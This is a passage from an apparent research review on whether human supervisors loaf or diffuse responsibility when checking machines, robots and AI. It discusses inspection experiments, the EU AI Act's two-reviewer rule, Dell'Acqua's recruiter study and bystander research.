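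Blinding does not always prevent loafing. In the 2016 plant experiment, partners loafed even though they could not see each other's results either. One likely reason is that a single diligent person could have checked nearly every diagnosis, which made a partner seem unnecessary. In the image search, people working alone found well under half of the targets, so they had good reason to think a second searcher would help. Competing work may also have contributed to loafing in the plant experiment, since checking took time from other tasks. But it cannot fully explain the loafing, because participants in the blinded 2022 experiment also had competing work and did not loaf.

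### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second check can add less than expected even when both people do their best. Suppose a fifth of all defects are cracks too fine for any inspector to see, and each inspector catches 87.5% of the others. One inspector catches 70% of all defects, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. Two catch only 79%, and adding more inspectors can never raise the total above 80%.

In general, if m is the chance that an inspector misses a particular defect, and two equally able inspectors search independently, the share of defects that both miss is

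(average of m)² + variance of m

The simple arithmetic includes only the first term. It is right if every defect is equally hard to find, because the variance is then zero. In the example, the average of m is 0.3 and its variance is about 0.12, so 21% of the defects get past both inspectors, instead of the 9% that the simple arithmetic gives.

Loafing reduces the number of defects each inspector catches, while shared blind spots leave that number unchanged but make inspectors miss the same defects more often than chance would predict. In the blinded image search, first inspectors found 49.7% of the targets and second inspectors 45.6%, so pairs whose misses were unrelated would have found about 73%. The actual pairs found 71%. This rough comparison suggests that shared blind spots had little effect, which is unsurprising because the targets were all the same letter and each was visible to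 several participants, whereas real defects vary more.

Automation can lead two people to make the same mistake. Two operators who read the same faulty sensor will both get the wrong temperature. In Skitka's experiment, the pilot and co-pilot received the same announcements from an automated aid, and if both relied on it for alerts, both would miss any event it failed to announce. That could explain why the co-pilots did not help, even if nobody loafed. Feedback on each person's effort would not solve this problem. The second supervisor would need different information, such as readings from a separate sensor, or at least a different method of checking.

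### Sagan's argument against simply adding people

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. The designer and psychologist Don Norman summarises Sagan's reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). Safeguards that look independent can fail together, as when damage to one part of a DC-10 airliner cut all its duplicate hydraulic lines. People shirk when they know others are checking. They also take greater risks when they think a backup will protect them.

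Norman's example of shirking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each of them less thorough. But they may have been thorough and all missed the error for the same reason, for instance if they worked from the same wrong drawing.

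Sagan also calculated what would happen if each extra person made everyone on the team about 15% less reliable. According to Cymek and colleagues, he found that teams of two or three do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. The inspectors from the earlier example show the same pattern if each of them loses 15 percentage points for every colleague. One inspector catches 70% of defects, two together catch 80%, three catch 78% and four catch 68%.

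This depends on effort falling steadily as the team grows, but in the classic experiments most of the drop came with the first companion. Men who thought they were shouting in a group of six still made 74% of their solo effort. Six independent inspectors who loafed to that extent would together catch about 99% of the defects. If a large team catches fewer, shared blind spots are a more likely cause than loafing.

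The risk-taking argument would apply if first inspectors became careless because they expected someone else to catch their mistakes. None of the sequential experiments found this, but they were short laboratory sessions, and people may behave differently after relying on a backup for years.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that Sagan's argument is consistent, but not how much real guards shirk. Matthew Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The experiments on checking support Bunn's more cautious conclusion, since pairs usually outperformed individuals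 and no experiment found that they did worse.

### Two reviewers under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union legally requires more than one human checker for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on camera with a database of faces. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

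The rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the wording of Article 14 but set new dates for it. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market or in use by then will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

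Because both reviewers must confirm a match, either can stop a false one. If each recognises 70% of false matches and they work independently, the pair will stop 91%. Either can also block a correct match. If each rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair will reject 19%. That may be acceptable, since the rule exists to protect people from the consequences of a false match.

The word "separately" does not clearly require a blinded check. According to Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, one of the two reviewers can be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their verifications automatically. Neither text forbids the second reviewer from seeing that a colleague has already confirmed the match. An organisation could easily hide the first reviewer's decision, and the chemical plant experiments suggest it should, especially if the first reviewer is usually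 right and the second has other work to do.

Article 12 of the Act requires the logs to identify the people who verified each result, but a logged name does not show how carefully that person compared the faces. To give reviewers useful individual feedback, the organisation could add some matches that it knows to be false and tell each reviewer how many she caught. This could also reveal blind spots that reviewers share. A face-recognition system selects people who resemble the person being sought, so its false matches may well fool both reviewers.

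Article 14 also names automation bias. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables supervisors to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output. Skitka's experiment offers some support for this approach. Students who learned about omission and commission errors during training followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after the usual training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. The training had no effect on omission errors, but accepting a false match is a commission error, so it could help biometric reviewers too. Awareness of automation bias does not address social loafing, however, which Article 14 does not mention. A reviewer may know that the system makes mistakes and still give a match only a quick look because a colleague will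 check it too.

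## Whether people loaf when their partner is a machine

When the first checker is a machine, some of the usual reasons for loafing grow stronger and others disappear. A robot cannot notice that its partner is slacking or think less of her for it. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about delegation, which can strain a relationship between colleagues but has fewer social drawbacks when the partner is an AI. People also ease off in groups because they suspect the others of shirking, but nobody suspects a robot of that. Only a few experiments have looked at what people actually do.

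### Filling gift bags with a robot

Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), in *Social Loafing with Robots*, asked participants to fill gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls while also working on a second task. Each participant's partner was either a robot or a human confederate of the researchers. In one condition the two partners worked separately. In the other they put their bags into a shared box, and participants knew that the researchers would evaluate the pair together. The researchers expected people to loaf with both kinds of partner, but more with the robot because they would feel less judged.

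The number of bags participants filled in six minutes did not differ between conditions, nor did the number they filled wrongly. But participants reported the least effort when they shared the task with the robot. They also thought the robot performed worse than the human partner, which is a little puzzling because a weak partner usually gives people more reason to work. The result fits better with the explanation that participants felt less judged.

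Self-reports are weak evidence, though. In human teams, people did not report measurable drops in their own effort, whereas participants here reported a drop that the study did not detect. Counting bags may have been too crude a measure, as Onnasch and Panayotidis suggested, or participants may barely have felt part of a team. People may also find it less embarrassing to admit to low effort when their partner is a robot. In a later paper, Onnasch and co-authors called the difference only a tendency.

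### The circuit-board experiment in full

That later paper, the circuit-board study by Cymek and colleagues, comes much closer to real supervision. Its 42 participants, all students, first watched a robot arm called Panda move a camera over a tray of boards, then sat down at a computer behind a partition. Twenty rechecked boards that Panda had supposedly inspected. The other 22 worked alone while Panda appeared to inspect different boards nearby, so the presence of a robot cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups. Panda did not actually inspect any boards, and the researchers had prepared its marks in advance.

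Everyone spent about 90 minutes searching the same 320 images, in four blocks of 80. As in Cymek's search for the letter E, participants uncovered each image by moving a small window with the mouse, and the software recorded their search. Each block contained 24 defects. Panda's partners saw all 24 correctly marked in each of the first three blocks, but only 19 in the fourth. People who worked alone saw no marks.

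Panda's partners found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Afterwards, both groups said they had tried hard, done well and felt responsible for the task, with no significant differences between them.

Cymek and colleagues had predicted that Panda's partners would search less of each board, for less time, and that this decline would grow as they learned how reliable Panda was. When this did not happen, they suggested that participants had loafed in a way that mouse data could not show, by making the same search movements with less mental effort.

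The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports Z = −1.83 and a p-value of .029 for the difference in defects found. A p-value that low fits only a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that people do better with the robot. The usual two-sided test would give about .07, above the conventional limit of .05. Cymek and colleagues had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the paper does not say they used one. Scores also varied much more among Panda's partners (a standard deviation of 1.6 defects, against 0.9), so a few people who missed nearly everything may account for much of the gap.

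The experiment also does not show that both groups searched equally hard. Cymek and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect large differences between the groups, but they could have missed a moderate one. Their tests of area and time also left out the fourth block, the only one in which Panda missed anything, although the averages for that block look similar too. Because the paper does not report false alarms, we cannot tell whether Panda's partners had become worse at recognising defects or only more reluctant to report them.

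### Looking but not seeing

An inspector can look at a crack without noticing it. Cymek and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and cite two earlier studies. In one, from 2012, people working with an automated assistance system opened the information that would have revealed its error, but they still missed the error and had no idea what that information was. In the other, from 2007, most of the pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

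These failures differ somewhat. The people in the 2012 study seem not to have taken in the information at all, while the pilots may have read the display correctly without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Someone supervising an AI agent could fail in either way, by scrolling past a command without reading it or by reading it without realising which files it would delete.

If participants looked at defects without noticing them, that would explain how two groups could search equally long and find different numbers of defects. After 240 boards, moving the window back and forth has become a routine that a person can keep up while thinking about something else. But the experiment did not measure this inattention directly. The mouse recordings could show which of the missed defects participants had uncovered, and for how long, and which they never looked at. The paper does not report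 this. Cymek and colleagues suggest that future studies measure mental engagement with EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain.

Even clear evidence that people looked without seeing would not show that they were loafing, because people can evidently stop processing what they see when they aren't sharing the work with anything they regard as a partner. The participants in the 2012 study were using an assistance system, and the pilots were watching instruments.

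### Trust in the marks and the missing control

Only the participants who worked with Panda saw marks, and by the end of the third block they had seen it mark all 72 defects. They had good reason to believe that an unmarked board was sound. Cymek and colleagues mention that these participants may have become less suspicious. This would be automation complacency, which means checking a machine less than its actual reliability warrants and can occur without a team.

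The marks also changed the task, because for the first hour people working with Panda had no unmarked defects to find, while people working alone found about 19 in every block. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and those working alone had far more practice at spotting defects for themselves.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show three groups the same boards with the same marks and the same five misses. One group would hear that the marks came from a colleague, another from a robot partner, and a third from ordinary inspection software. All three would need the same information about how accurate the marks were. Otherwise people might trust a robot more than a colleague, and the researchers would mistake this for a social effect. A fourth group would work alone on boards with every defect removed except the last five.

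| Main cause of the missed defects | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Rare defects and lack of practice | All four groups miss about the same number |
| Trust in the marks | The three groups with marks miss the same number, and the fourth misses fewer |
| Loafing with any partner | The colleague and robot groups miss more than the software group |
| Loafing only with people | The colleague group misses more than the robot and software groups |

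The researchers could also tell half the people in each group that each person's finds will be scored separately. This should help people who are loafing, since individual evaluation reduces loafing in human pairs. It should help less with people who believe there is nothing left to find.

None of the experiments with robots or AI described here includes this full comparison, but some approximate parts of it. In Cymek's 2024 image search, where the marks supposedly came from a human partner, second inspectors found almost as many unmarked targets as people working alone. This doesn't establish that a robot's marks impair inspection more than a person's, because the image search and the circuit-board task are too different to compare directly. People working alone found only about a third of the targets in the image search, compared with 85% of the five circuit-board defects.

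*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) describes an experiment in which a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI. Teams with this "AI" performed worse than all-human teams, especially on hard tasks, and further sessions did not significantly improve their results. Believing that a partner is an AI can apparently affect a team's performance even when the partner is a person. But the hard tasks demanded a lot of coordination, so a poorer result doesn't necessarily mean that anyone tried less.

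*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) gives a reason to expect less loafing with machines than with people. In the study, 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank lending. They rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. The difference is small, and these are ratings of responsibility rather than measures of effort, but the result conflicts with the idea that people hand responsibility to a machine as readily as to a colleague.

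### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the most widely discussed experiment on effort and AI, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each application than those with a worse one. The experiment did not involve a team in the ordinary sense.

Dell'Acqua began with a model of why this might happen. Suppose a recruiter gains 1 point for a correct decision, and careful checking always gives the right answer but takes effort equivalent to 0.2 points. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking raises her chance of being right by 0.25, so it is worth the effort. If the AI is right 85% of the time, checking adds only 0.15, so she does better to accept the recommendation. She would then be right every time with the worse AI but only 85% of the time with the better one.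 In the full model, the AI can be more confident about some candidates than others, but the recruiter still weighs the effort of checking against its benefit.

In the experiment, the recruiters had to pick out applicants who were good at mathematics. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, practised with it on eight applications with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The estimates below come from the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

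| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions by recruiters | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI hardly loafed compared with those who had no AI. They were 1.4 seconds faster per application, which was not a statistically significant difference, and opened as many sections of each application. Recruiters with the 75% AI took 50% longer than those with no AI. They may have been making up for a weak partner, as people sometimes do in human teams, but they may also have needed the time to decide between their own judgement and a recommendation they did not quite trust.

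The effect on accuracy is less certain. Recruiters with the worse AI were correct about one percentage point more often than those with the better AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .52). They also scored higher on a ten-point measure that took their confidence into account, but the statistical significance was borderline (p = .05 or .06, depending on the analysis).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a more basic objection. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed its recommendations. They were right 74% of the time because they overruled it too often, not because they had stopped paying attention. The model does not predict this because it assumes that a person who makes an effort is always right, whereas recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. Collins also points out that the instructions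 described one AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

### What later studies of effort found

Dell'Acqua's paper remains an early result. His later work still cites it as a working paper, and no exact replication seems to have appeared. The closest is a large fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026). Participants judged whether statements were true, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability. They could search for evidence, and the researchers recorded how often they searched and how long they took.

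When participants saw the AI's estimate, the share of statements for which they used outside sources fell from 69% to 63%, and the time they took fell from 48 to 45 seconds. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the drop in time was similar, with people who had the better of two AIs taking about 7% less time than people who had none. Only the larger experiment could reliably establish that people spend slightly less time when they have a fairly good AI. Agarwal and colleagues describe their result as a drop of around a tenth and contrast it with a drop of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment, but the 40% is the difference between the better AI and the worse one.

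The fact-checkers were right 72% of the time with the AI's estimate and 69% without it, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the fact-checkers' lower effort reduced their accuracy only a little. The researchers found no advantage in withholding precise information from people to keep them alert, although Dell'Acqua's results might seem to support doing so. Like the recruiters, the fact-checkers relied on the AI too little when it was confident, mainly because they overrated their own information.

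Effort can also fall much further. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), people generally chose worse with an AI helper than alone, mainly because those who had to avoid losses, rather than make gains, cut their effort sharply. They explored new options about as much as before but did less to fine-tune promising ones. They may have overestimated the helper. People who were working for gains and knew the value of the best possible choice did not significantly reduce their effort, perhaps because they could see how much more they could gain.

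People may also make less effort when they trust a machine too little. In an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua, Bruce Kogut and Patryk Perkowski, teams played a Super Mario video game, sometimes with an automated player. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* summarises the result as showing that adding AI can hurt a team. Dell'Acqua cites the experiment as evidence that people who mistrust an AI may make less effort with it than with a human partner. A supervisor might therefore slacken either because the machine seems too good to need checking or because working with it seems pointless. Better information about the machine's accuracy would help in either case, but only if she has misjudged it.

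### An AI with a seat at the table

If loafing with machines is social, it should depend on how much the machine seems part of the group. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, with 18 pairs of friends, partners or colleagues. Each pair held three video discussions about plans for a fictional school, with a talking AI agent called Lisa. In one discussion, Lisa sat at a virtual round table and could speak whenever there was a pause. In another, it stayed at the edge of the screen until somebody invited it in. In the third, it was absent from the shared discussion, and people consulted it in private breakout rooms.

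One person in each pair was told to hold a strong preference, and the other a flexible one. Those with strong preferences reported less loafing when Lisa sat at the table than when she stayed in the breakout rooms. Among those with flexible preferences, reported loafing did not differ significantly. The overall result for the strong-preference group is borderline, because the paper gives a p-value of .046 but its test statistic (a chi-squared of 5.76 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to about .056.

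People with strong preferences reported more loafing in the breakout rooms, where participants treated Lisa more like a tool. Making an AI more like a colleague did not encourage them to leave the work to it. One possible reason is that the human partner could see everything at the table. Participants said they were politer to Lisa there because they feared the other person's judgement, and the same fear may have kept them working. The three arrangements also differed in how much control people had over Lisa. Every discussion included her, so the study can compare ways of including an AI but can't show whether having one makes people loaf.

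### Teammate or tool

Some researchers think it natural to call a machine a teammate. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people readily see a computer as a team partner and apply social rules to it. According to Cymek and colleagues, these rules include politeness and assumptions about gender. It may be enough to tell people that they are working with the computer and that the two will be judged together, so Onnasch and Panayotidis told their participants this. Cymek and colleagues also describe a study that tested people on simple and complex tasks, either alone or with a human or robot present. The robot's presence affected performance as theories of social facilitation predict, and so did the human's.

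Generative AI has strengthened this view. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment in a large organisation, notes that earlier research mostly treated AI as a tool, like a spreadsheet, although language models often act more like people. Professionals who used AI in the experiment reported more positive emotions, which Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues take as a sign that AI can fill part of the social and motivational role of a human teammate. But people can also enjoy using a good tool, so this finding alone does not show that they felt part of a team.

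Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, argues that AI is a tool and that researchers should stop calling it a collaborator, just as nobody says a pianist collaborates with a piano. His main reason is moral. AI systems reproduce the judgements of people who labelled their training data, often for very low pay, and calling the system a collaborator gives it credit that belongs to them. He also argues that AI differs from a human collaborator in some important respects. One of his examples is that language models learn from text alone. He expected this to change, and systems that take part in spoken conversation have already made the example less persuasive, but his moral argument does not depend on it.

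In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue that a commercial product, however helpful, is not a collaborator. Collaborators, in their view, have roughly similar standing as agents who can act intentionally and bear moral responsibility in comparable ways.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nass and his colleagues described how people react to computers, while Sarkar, and Evans and her co-authors, discuss what AI systems are and how people ought to speak of them. A supervisor could treat a robot as a colleague even though it isn't one, just as people can be polite to a computer they know has no feelings. She might then loaf for social reasons even if she is mistaken about what her partner is.

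People can also respond to a machine without regarding it as a teammate, so its effect on their attention doesn't show that they see it as one. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) gave 20 teams a puzzle and a voice assistant that was either helpful or misleading. People were 1.5 times as likely to discuss objects the assistant had mentioned as objects it had not. They picked up some of its vocabulary even when they knew it was unhelpful, did not trust it and did not consider it a real team member.

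### What "social" means in social loafing

If a supervisor thinks of a machine as a group member, the research on human teams should apply. Calling the robot a partner, or judging it and the inspector together, should change how hard she works. The remedies for loafing in human teams should also help, such as evaluating her separately or giving her a part of the board that the robot does not inspect.

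If the person overseeing a machine sees it only as a tool, what looks like loafing is a decision about how much checking the tool needs. Engineers are not loafing when they stop checking a calculator's arithmetic. The effort people put into checking a tool should depend on how accurate it is, how serious a mistake would be and how hard its output is to check, but not on whether anyone calls it a partner. In Dell'Acqua's model the machine is only a tool, since the model includes no group and nobody to judge the recruiter.

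Much of the theory of social loafing, including the Collective Effort Model, does not depend on the partner being human. An inspector's search is as dispensable when a robot catches 98% of defects as when a colleague does. Her manager may or may not evaluate her work in either case. A machine partner removes the reasons to loaf or work hard that depend on the partner's mind, such as resentment of a colleague's shirking or fear of their disapproval.

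This makes the definition of social loafing hard to apply, because it refers to a task done with others. If "others" includes machines, anyone who checks less because a machine has already checked is loafing, even someone who has sensibly concluded that the machine is reliable. The term would then describe the drop in effort without explaining it. If "others" means only people, nobody can loaf with a robot, even someone who thinks of it as a teammate. It would be more useful to call loafing social only when people do less because they believe they have a partner, and not just because they think that partner is accurate. By that standard, neither the circuit-board experiment nor the recruiters' experiment has yet shown social loafing with a machine.

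## Diffusion of responsibility between people and machines

A supervisor who notices a possible problem can fail to act because she feels less responsible when someone or something else could act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. For example, an inspector who sees a faint line on a circuit board might leave it for the robot, or for whoever tests the finished product. Psychologists developed the idea to explain why witnesses to emergencies fail to help. Researchers now apply it to people who work with machines, but they use "responsibility" to mean several things that don't always increase or decrease together.

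### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched without helping her. According to Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, later researchers found no evidence for the 38 passive witnesses, but the story had already prompted Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, to test whether people help less when they know others could help too.

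Students at New York University each sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom, supposedly about the problems of college life. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter said he would not be listening. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One of the recorded students mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, choked and went quiet. The real participant could not tell whether anyone else was responding. The researchers timed how long she took to leave her room and find the assistant in the corridor, and ended the experiment after six minutes.

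| Who the participant thought could hear | Participants | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one witness would have reported it by then |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only her | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| Her and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Her and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is a calculation, because each session had only one real witness. If each of n witnesses has a chance P of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is

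1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

If five witnesses each have a 31% chance of helping and act independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. By the end of the seizure, the victim would have been about as likely to get help with five witnesses as with one, but he would have waited longer. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had gone for help, while none of those who believed there were four other witnesses had. Such a delay could matter a great deal in a chemical plant.

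Darley and Latané concluded that the other witnesses had made each participant feel less responsible, but they inferred this from the delays and never measured it. Participants said they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these people were still torn over whether to help when the experiment ended. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) have since proposed that other bystanders increase a witness's distress, which makes some people freeze. The trembling hands fit that explanation at least as well as Darley and Latané's.

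### Other reasons why bystanders hold back

Diffusion of responsibility is one of three mechanisms that Latané and Steve Nida distinguished in a 1981 review. Stalder (2008) re-examined that review in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*. An operator in a busy control room who sees a strange temperature reading may fail to act for three different reasons. She may take her colleagues' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. She may suspect a real fault but worry about looking foolish if she stops the plant because of a broken sensor. The third reason is diffusion of responsibility, where she is sure of the fault and indifferent to embarrassment but still waits because any of her colleagues could press the button.

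Latané and Nida argued that diffusion is the only one of the three processes that operates when witnesses know about each other but cannot communicate, as in the seizure experiment. This may not be entirely right, because Darley and Latané reported that participants feared making fools of themselves by overreacting. But lone witnesses could have had the same fear, so it does not obviously explain why they acted sooner than participants who knew of other witnesses.

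A witness may also believe that somebody has already called for help. Darley and Latané listed this belief among the reasons witnesses fail to act, but it differs from feeling less responsible. Someone who thinks an ambulance is on its way might feel fully responsible for the victim but see nothing left to do.

These mechanisms are even more distinct when the other party is a machine. If a robot leaves a crack unmarked, the inspector may conclude that the crack is harmless, just as the operator was reassured by her colleagues' calm. The inspector has then misjudged the board, but she may still feel responsible for it. Embarrassment requires a human audience, such as a manager who asks why she overruled an expensive robot. Diffusion in the strict sense requires her to believe that the machine could deal with the problem itself. An automatic shutdown system could do so, but a program that only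 makes recommendations or a robot that has finished its inspection could not.

### What later bystander research corrected

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and confirmed that individuals help less when others are present. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). It was smaller in dangerous situations, when a perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. The researchers explain this by saying that people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly and become more agitated by it, which makes them more likely to help. A hairline crack or an odd line in a log does not look like an emergency, so supervisors of automated systems may be more prone to diffusion of responsibility than witnesses to a fight. The meta-analysis did not test this, because it covered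 only situations in which people needed help.

A victim's chance of getting help can rise with the number of witnesses even as each witness becomes less likely to help. After Stalder corrected a small arithmetical error in Latané and Nida's review, victims whose witnesses could not communicate were more likely to get help from a group (89%) than from one person (82%), and their chances improved as the group grew. Most of the group figures come from the same kind of calculation as the last column of the table above, but two studies of online requests for help used real groups and had similar results. When witnesses could see or talk to each other, group size had no clear effect on the victim's chance of getting help.

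In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. The researchers counted mild acts such as a calming gesture, but they missed anyone who intervened only by speaking because the footage had no sound.

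Philpot and colleagues point out that these results do not refute the bystander effect, because their study did not compare how people act alone with how they act in a group. On average, 16 bystanders were present at a conflict and about four intervened, so most bystanders could have left the matter to others even though the victim nearly always got help.

Large groups make up for diffusion because every extra witness is another person who might act. A machine may not make up for it in this way. To borrow the students' numbers for illustration, suppose that working with a robot made an inspector as reluctant to report a defect as one fellow witness made the students, so that her chance of reporting it fell from 85% to 62%. A human colleague who had also seen the defect would bring the chance that someone reported it back up to 86%. A robot that had failed to detect the defect could not report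 it, so the chance would stay at 62%. More generally, when a machine misses an error, it can still weaken the supervisor's sense of responsibility, but it doesn't provide a second chance that someone will act.

### How diffusion differs from loafing

Social loafing concerns how hard each person works, while diffusion of responsibility concerns whether anyone acts. When people pull a rope together, each person's effort adds to the total, but in the seizure experiment, one report was enough.

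Supervisors have to search for defects, which takes sustained effort, and report them, which is a single act. An inspector who skims a board because a colleague will check it again is loafing. If she finds a crack and leaves it for the colleague to report, responsibility has diffused. Both cases look the same from the outside, as a missed defect. A researcher could tell them apart by asking her to note privately every defect she sees, including any she decides not to report, though the request might make her more careful. Signal detection measures would also help by showing whether her sensitivity or her criterion had changed.

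The line between social loafing and diffusion of responsibility blurs when people leave it to others to start checking. Two developers may both receive an alert about an AI agent, and each may leave the log unopened because the other could read it. The log then goes unchecked, rather than being checked carelessly.

A partner's ability may also affect loafing and diffusion of responsibility differently. People loaf more when they expect a co-worker to do well. In one version of the seizure experiment, the other witness was supposedly a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards, but this made no detectable difference to how fast participants responded. All five participants in that version reported the seizure before it ended. Five people are too few to settle the question, and fetching the experimenter took no medical skill, so participants had little reason to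 leave it to the student.

### Four meanings of responsibility

In research on people and machines, "responsibility" can refer to at least four things:

- **Felt responsibility before acting** is a person's sense that a problem is hers to deal with.
- **Sense of agency** is the feeling that she causes or controls what happens.
- **Blame** is what people assign after something has gone wrong, to others or to themselves.
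- **Formal accountability** is what a law, contract or company rule requires somebody to answer for.

Suppose a factory installs a robot to inspect its boards and, to reassure customers, requires the human inspector to sign for each one. Her formal accountability increases because every board now carries her name, but she may feel less responsible for finding cracks because the robot has already looked for them. Her sense of agency may also weaken if she spends most of her day confirming the robot's marks. When a faulty board reaches a customer, the manager looks up the signature, and she gets more of the blame than she would have before.

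Only the first kind directly concerns diffusion as a cause of inaction, though the others may influence inaction. Someone who expects to be blamed might check more carefully, and someone who feels she has no control might stop trying. These are hypotheses about motivation, and measuring blame or control does not confirm them.

### Felt control with a virtual partner

In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), participants watched a circle grow on a screen and could stop it by pressing a key. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the maximum. They worked alone in some rounds and with Bobby, a virtual agent that could also stop the circle, in others. Bobby was a simple program that responded in 30% of rounds, and only when the circle had nearly reached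 its full size.

After each round, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. In the first experiment, which analyzed data from 123 people, ratings averaged 69 when participants worked alone and 63 when they worked with Bobby. In the second, with 102 people, the average fell from 72 to 62. Le and colleagues excluded rounds in which participants did not act, so people felt less in control even when they had stopped the circle themselves. The second experiment also included rounds in which Bobby watched but could not intervene. Ratings in those rounds averaged 70, not significantly different from working alone. Bobby's ability to act lowered the ratings, as the idea of diffusion would predict.

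One drawback of explicit agency ratings, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* entry points out, is that "Did you do that?" is an odd question when nobody else could have done it. Researchers therefore also use indirect measures such as temporal binding, which relies on people's tendency to underestimate the time between their own action and its effect. Le and colleagues played a tone when the circle stopped, changed the circle's colour up to a second or so later, and asked participants to hold down a key for as long as they thought the gap had lasted. In the first experiment, people who had worked alone reproduced 98% of the true interval, and those who had worked with Bobby 91%. In the second, the figures were 89% and 84%. On the usual interpretation, the shorter estimates mean that people had a stronger sense of agency with Bobby, even though they reported less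 control.

Le and colleagues suggest that both results are right because they concern different things. Participants consciously took account of what Bobby might do, which made the outcome feel less like their own. At a lower level, choosing to act when they could have left it to Bobby may have strengthened binding, as having a choice tends to do. But the evidence for stronger binding is fairly weak. Across both experiments, the binding data were only about three times as likely if Bobby had an effect as if he had none, whereas for the control ratings the ratio was over a thousand. Researchers also disagree about whether binding measures agency at all, since it can occur between a cause and an effect that nobody intended.

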